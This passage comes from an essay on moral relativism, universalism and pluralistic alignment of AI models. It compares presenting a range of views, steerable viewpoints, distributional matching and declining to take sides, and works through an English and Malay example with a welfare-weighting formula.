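Universalists, who think that some moral judgments are true for everyone, deny that the disagreements are so deep. In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) describes their argument that societies may apply the same basic values in different conditions. Two societies that both want old people to be secure could disagree about care homes because only one has pensions. Universalists also point out that bans on lying, stealing and killing are widespread, and that versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist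 texts.

Relativists reply that different conditions explain only some disagreements. Wong's examples of disagreements they don't explain include the moral status of a foetus and whether it is right to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred others. Relativists hold that one society may start from the good of family and community and another from individual rights, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

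Dissidents are a difficult case for relativism. If a society's standards determine what is right there, someone who opposes slavery in a slave-owning society seems to be wrong by definition. Relativists can answer that a society's fundamental standards may condemn what most of its members accept. American opponents of slavery, for instance, appealed to values that their country already professed. But this answer undermines the case for matching a model's values to those of its users. If most people can be wrong about what their society's standards imply, so can the average survey answer, and even a relativist has a reason not to copy it.

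Relativism also gives little support to the first step of the matching argument. The principle that every people deserves a service on its own terms is meant to apply to developers everywhere, but a consistent relativist can hold it only as one group's value. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers reject the popular idea that relativism implies tolerance. A universalist can accept the principle more easily, as a form of respect that everyone owes others.

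Agreement among models does not support universalism. All 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested were closer to American than to Chinese respondents, and most condemned roughly the same things. Universalists sometimes treat agreement as evidence because informed and reasonable people have reached the same conclusion separately. But the models probably share much of their training text and methods, so their answers are not independent.

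Some researchers look for common ground that depends on neither theory. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) discusses an "overlapping consensus", a set of principles that people with different moral beliefs can each accept for their own reasons. It proposes human rights as a basis, but acknowledges that relativists dispute their universality and that respecting them would not be enough to make AI ethical. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise rejects both a single doctrine and complete relativism. It favours values that leave room for liberty and for other views, but admits that some traditions put collective stability first, so a developer who follows its advice is still taking a side against those traditions.

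### Four alternatives and their costs

Developers can respond to disagreement among users without making a model match the majority's values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways for a model to accommodate different values. A fourth option is for the model to decline to take sides.

A model can present the range of reasonable views on a question. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable. They count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. They distinguish these answers from correct ones, which people can verify or nearly everyone accepts, whatever their background.

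The developer has to decide which views fall within the range. Too wide a range treats fringe opinions as equal to well-supported ones, while a narrow one can leave out views that many people hold. An answer could indicate how much support each view has, but Sorensen and colleagues note that models do this poorly. Answers that present several views are also long. Training a model to give them has become easier. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that works with one small model, whereas an earlier system needed several models for different communities and another to combine their answers.

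A steerable model answers from a viewpoint the user names, such as Catholic teaching or utilitarianism. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints to allow, and a broad label such as "African" can lead to stereotyped answers.

Steering a model towards a culture's norms also works unevenly. *The Culture Within* (2026) tested Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on documented social norms from 75 countries. Naming the country raised the share of free-form answers that followed the local norm by 14.5 to 22.8 percentage points, but did not consistently overcome the models' defaults. When the prompt stated a false norm, the models usually followed it, choosing the documented behaviour in only 29 to 44 per cent of two-option questions, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. Someone who misdescribes a culture, deliberately or not, can therefore cause the model to answer wrongly about it.

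*Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models respond when a user's preference conflicts with a custom. Models tended to set the custom aside when little was at stake or when everyone involved shared the preference. They followed custom more closely when the situation involved family obligations, hospitality or ritual. Users may therefore find a model harder to steer on matters that are important to them, such as a disagreement with relatives about marriage.

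Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 30 per cent of a country supports the death penalty, the model expresses support for it in 30 per cent of its replies. This is an odd way to give advice, because each user sees only one reply, in effect chosen at random. The model also expresses common but harmful opinions in proportion to how many people hold them, and a general chatbot has no obvious population to represent.

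Developers would also have to counteract post-training, which can move a model's answers further from those of the people it is meant to match. Sorensen and colleagues compared earlier models' answers to opinion questions with human survey answers, before and after post-training, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Gemma's distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.33 to 0.51, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53. All five pretrained models they tested moved further from the respondents on these questions, although GPT-3's distance from Japanese and American respondents barely increased.

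**Declining to take sides.** A model can explain the facts and the law without giving a verdict. This approach is easy to implement and predictable, and it reduces the influence of a few companies over public opinion. However, choosing which questions to treat as open is itself taking a position, and few people would want a model to stay neutral about whether slavery was wrong. Declining to give a verdict can also turn into refusing to answer at all, which withholds information as well as opinions.

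*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) criticises all three of Sorensen and colleagues' forms for taking too little account of how power, roles and institutions organise people's values. For instance, a list of the views in a village would not show that the elders can punish anyone who disagrees with them. The paper adds that a model should not give weight to every preference people express.

### One question in English and Malay

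Suppose one user asks a chatbot in English, "Should gay couples have the same legal rights as other couples?" and another asks the same question in Malay. In this invented example, 60 per cent of the chatbot's English-speaking users would say yes in a survey, but only 20 per cent of its Malay-speaking users would.

| Approach | Reply in English | Reply in Malay |
|---|---|---|
| Range of views | Arguments from equality, from religious teaching and about the limits of the state's role | The same, if the developer uses one standard of reasonableness for both languages |
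| User steers | The viewpoint the user names | The viewpoint the user names |
| Local distribution | Yes to 60 users in 100, no to 40 | Yes to 20 users in 100, no to 80 |
| No side taken | The relevant law and facts, without a verdict | The same |

Matching the local distribution gives the least defensible result. Many Malaysians speak both languages, and people in Singapore and Brunei also speak Malay, so the language of a question is weak evidence of the user's values. One person could get opposite answers by switching languages, as NurAI's users sometimes can. Under a strict majority rule, the model would be more predictable, but it would answer no to every Malay speaker, including those who are gay.

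Presenting a range of views has a similar problem if the developer determines which views are reasonable separately for each language. The Malay answer might then omit support for equal rights, and the English answer might omit support for criminal penalties. With a single standard for both languages, the two users would read the same arguments.

Steering helps users who know what to ask for. A Muslim student could ask for the reasoning of Islamic scholars, in either language, and then for a secular reply to it. But the model still needs a default for users who don't specify a viewpoint, and it should not assume that a user writing in Malay wants a religious answer.

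Declining to take sides works here because the question is about what the law should be. That response would fail a frightened nineteen-year-old who asks in Malay whether the police can arrest him or whether a treatment can change his sexuality, because he needs the same accurate answer he would get in English.

The most reasonable default is therefore to give the same facts and range of arguments in both languages, offer no verdict, and adopt a viewpoint when the user asks for one. But a religious conservative may object that the model presents a sin as a respectable option, and a gay user may object that it presents his equality as a matter for debate.

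Some developers will want a single answer for everyone anyway, and they have to decide how much a minority's objection counts. Sorensen and colleagues describe a formula for combining the ratings that different people give to an answer:

welfare = [average of jᵢ^(1 − α)]^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

Here jᵢ is person i's rating, and α sets how much extra weight the least satisfied people receive. When α is 1, the formula becomes the geometric mean. Suppose ten Malay speakers rate two answers out of 10. Nine give 9 to an answer that condemns equal rights, and the tenth, who is gay, gives it 1. All ten give 6 to an answer that sets out the range of views.

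| α | Answer that condemns | Range of views | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary average) | 8.2 | 6 | Condemns |
| 1 | 7.2 | 6 | Condemns |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6 | Range of views |
| Infinity (only the lowest rating counts) | 1 | 6 | Range of views |

The ratings are the same in every row, and only the weight on the unhappiest user changes. A survey could supply the ratings, but the developer would still have to choose α and defend that choice to the people it disappoints.
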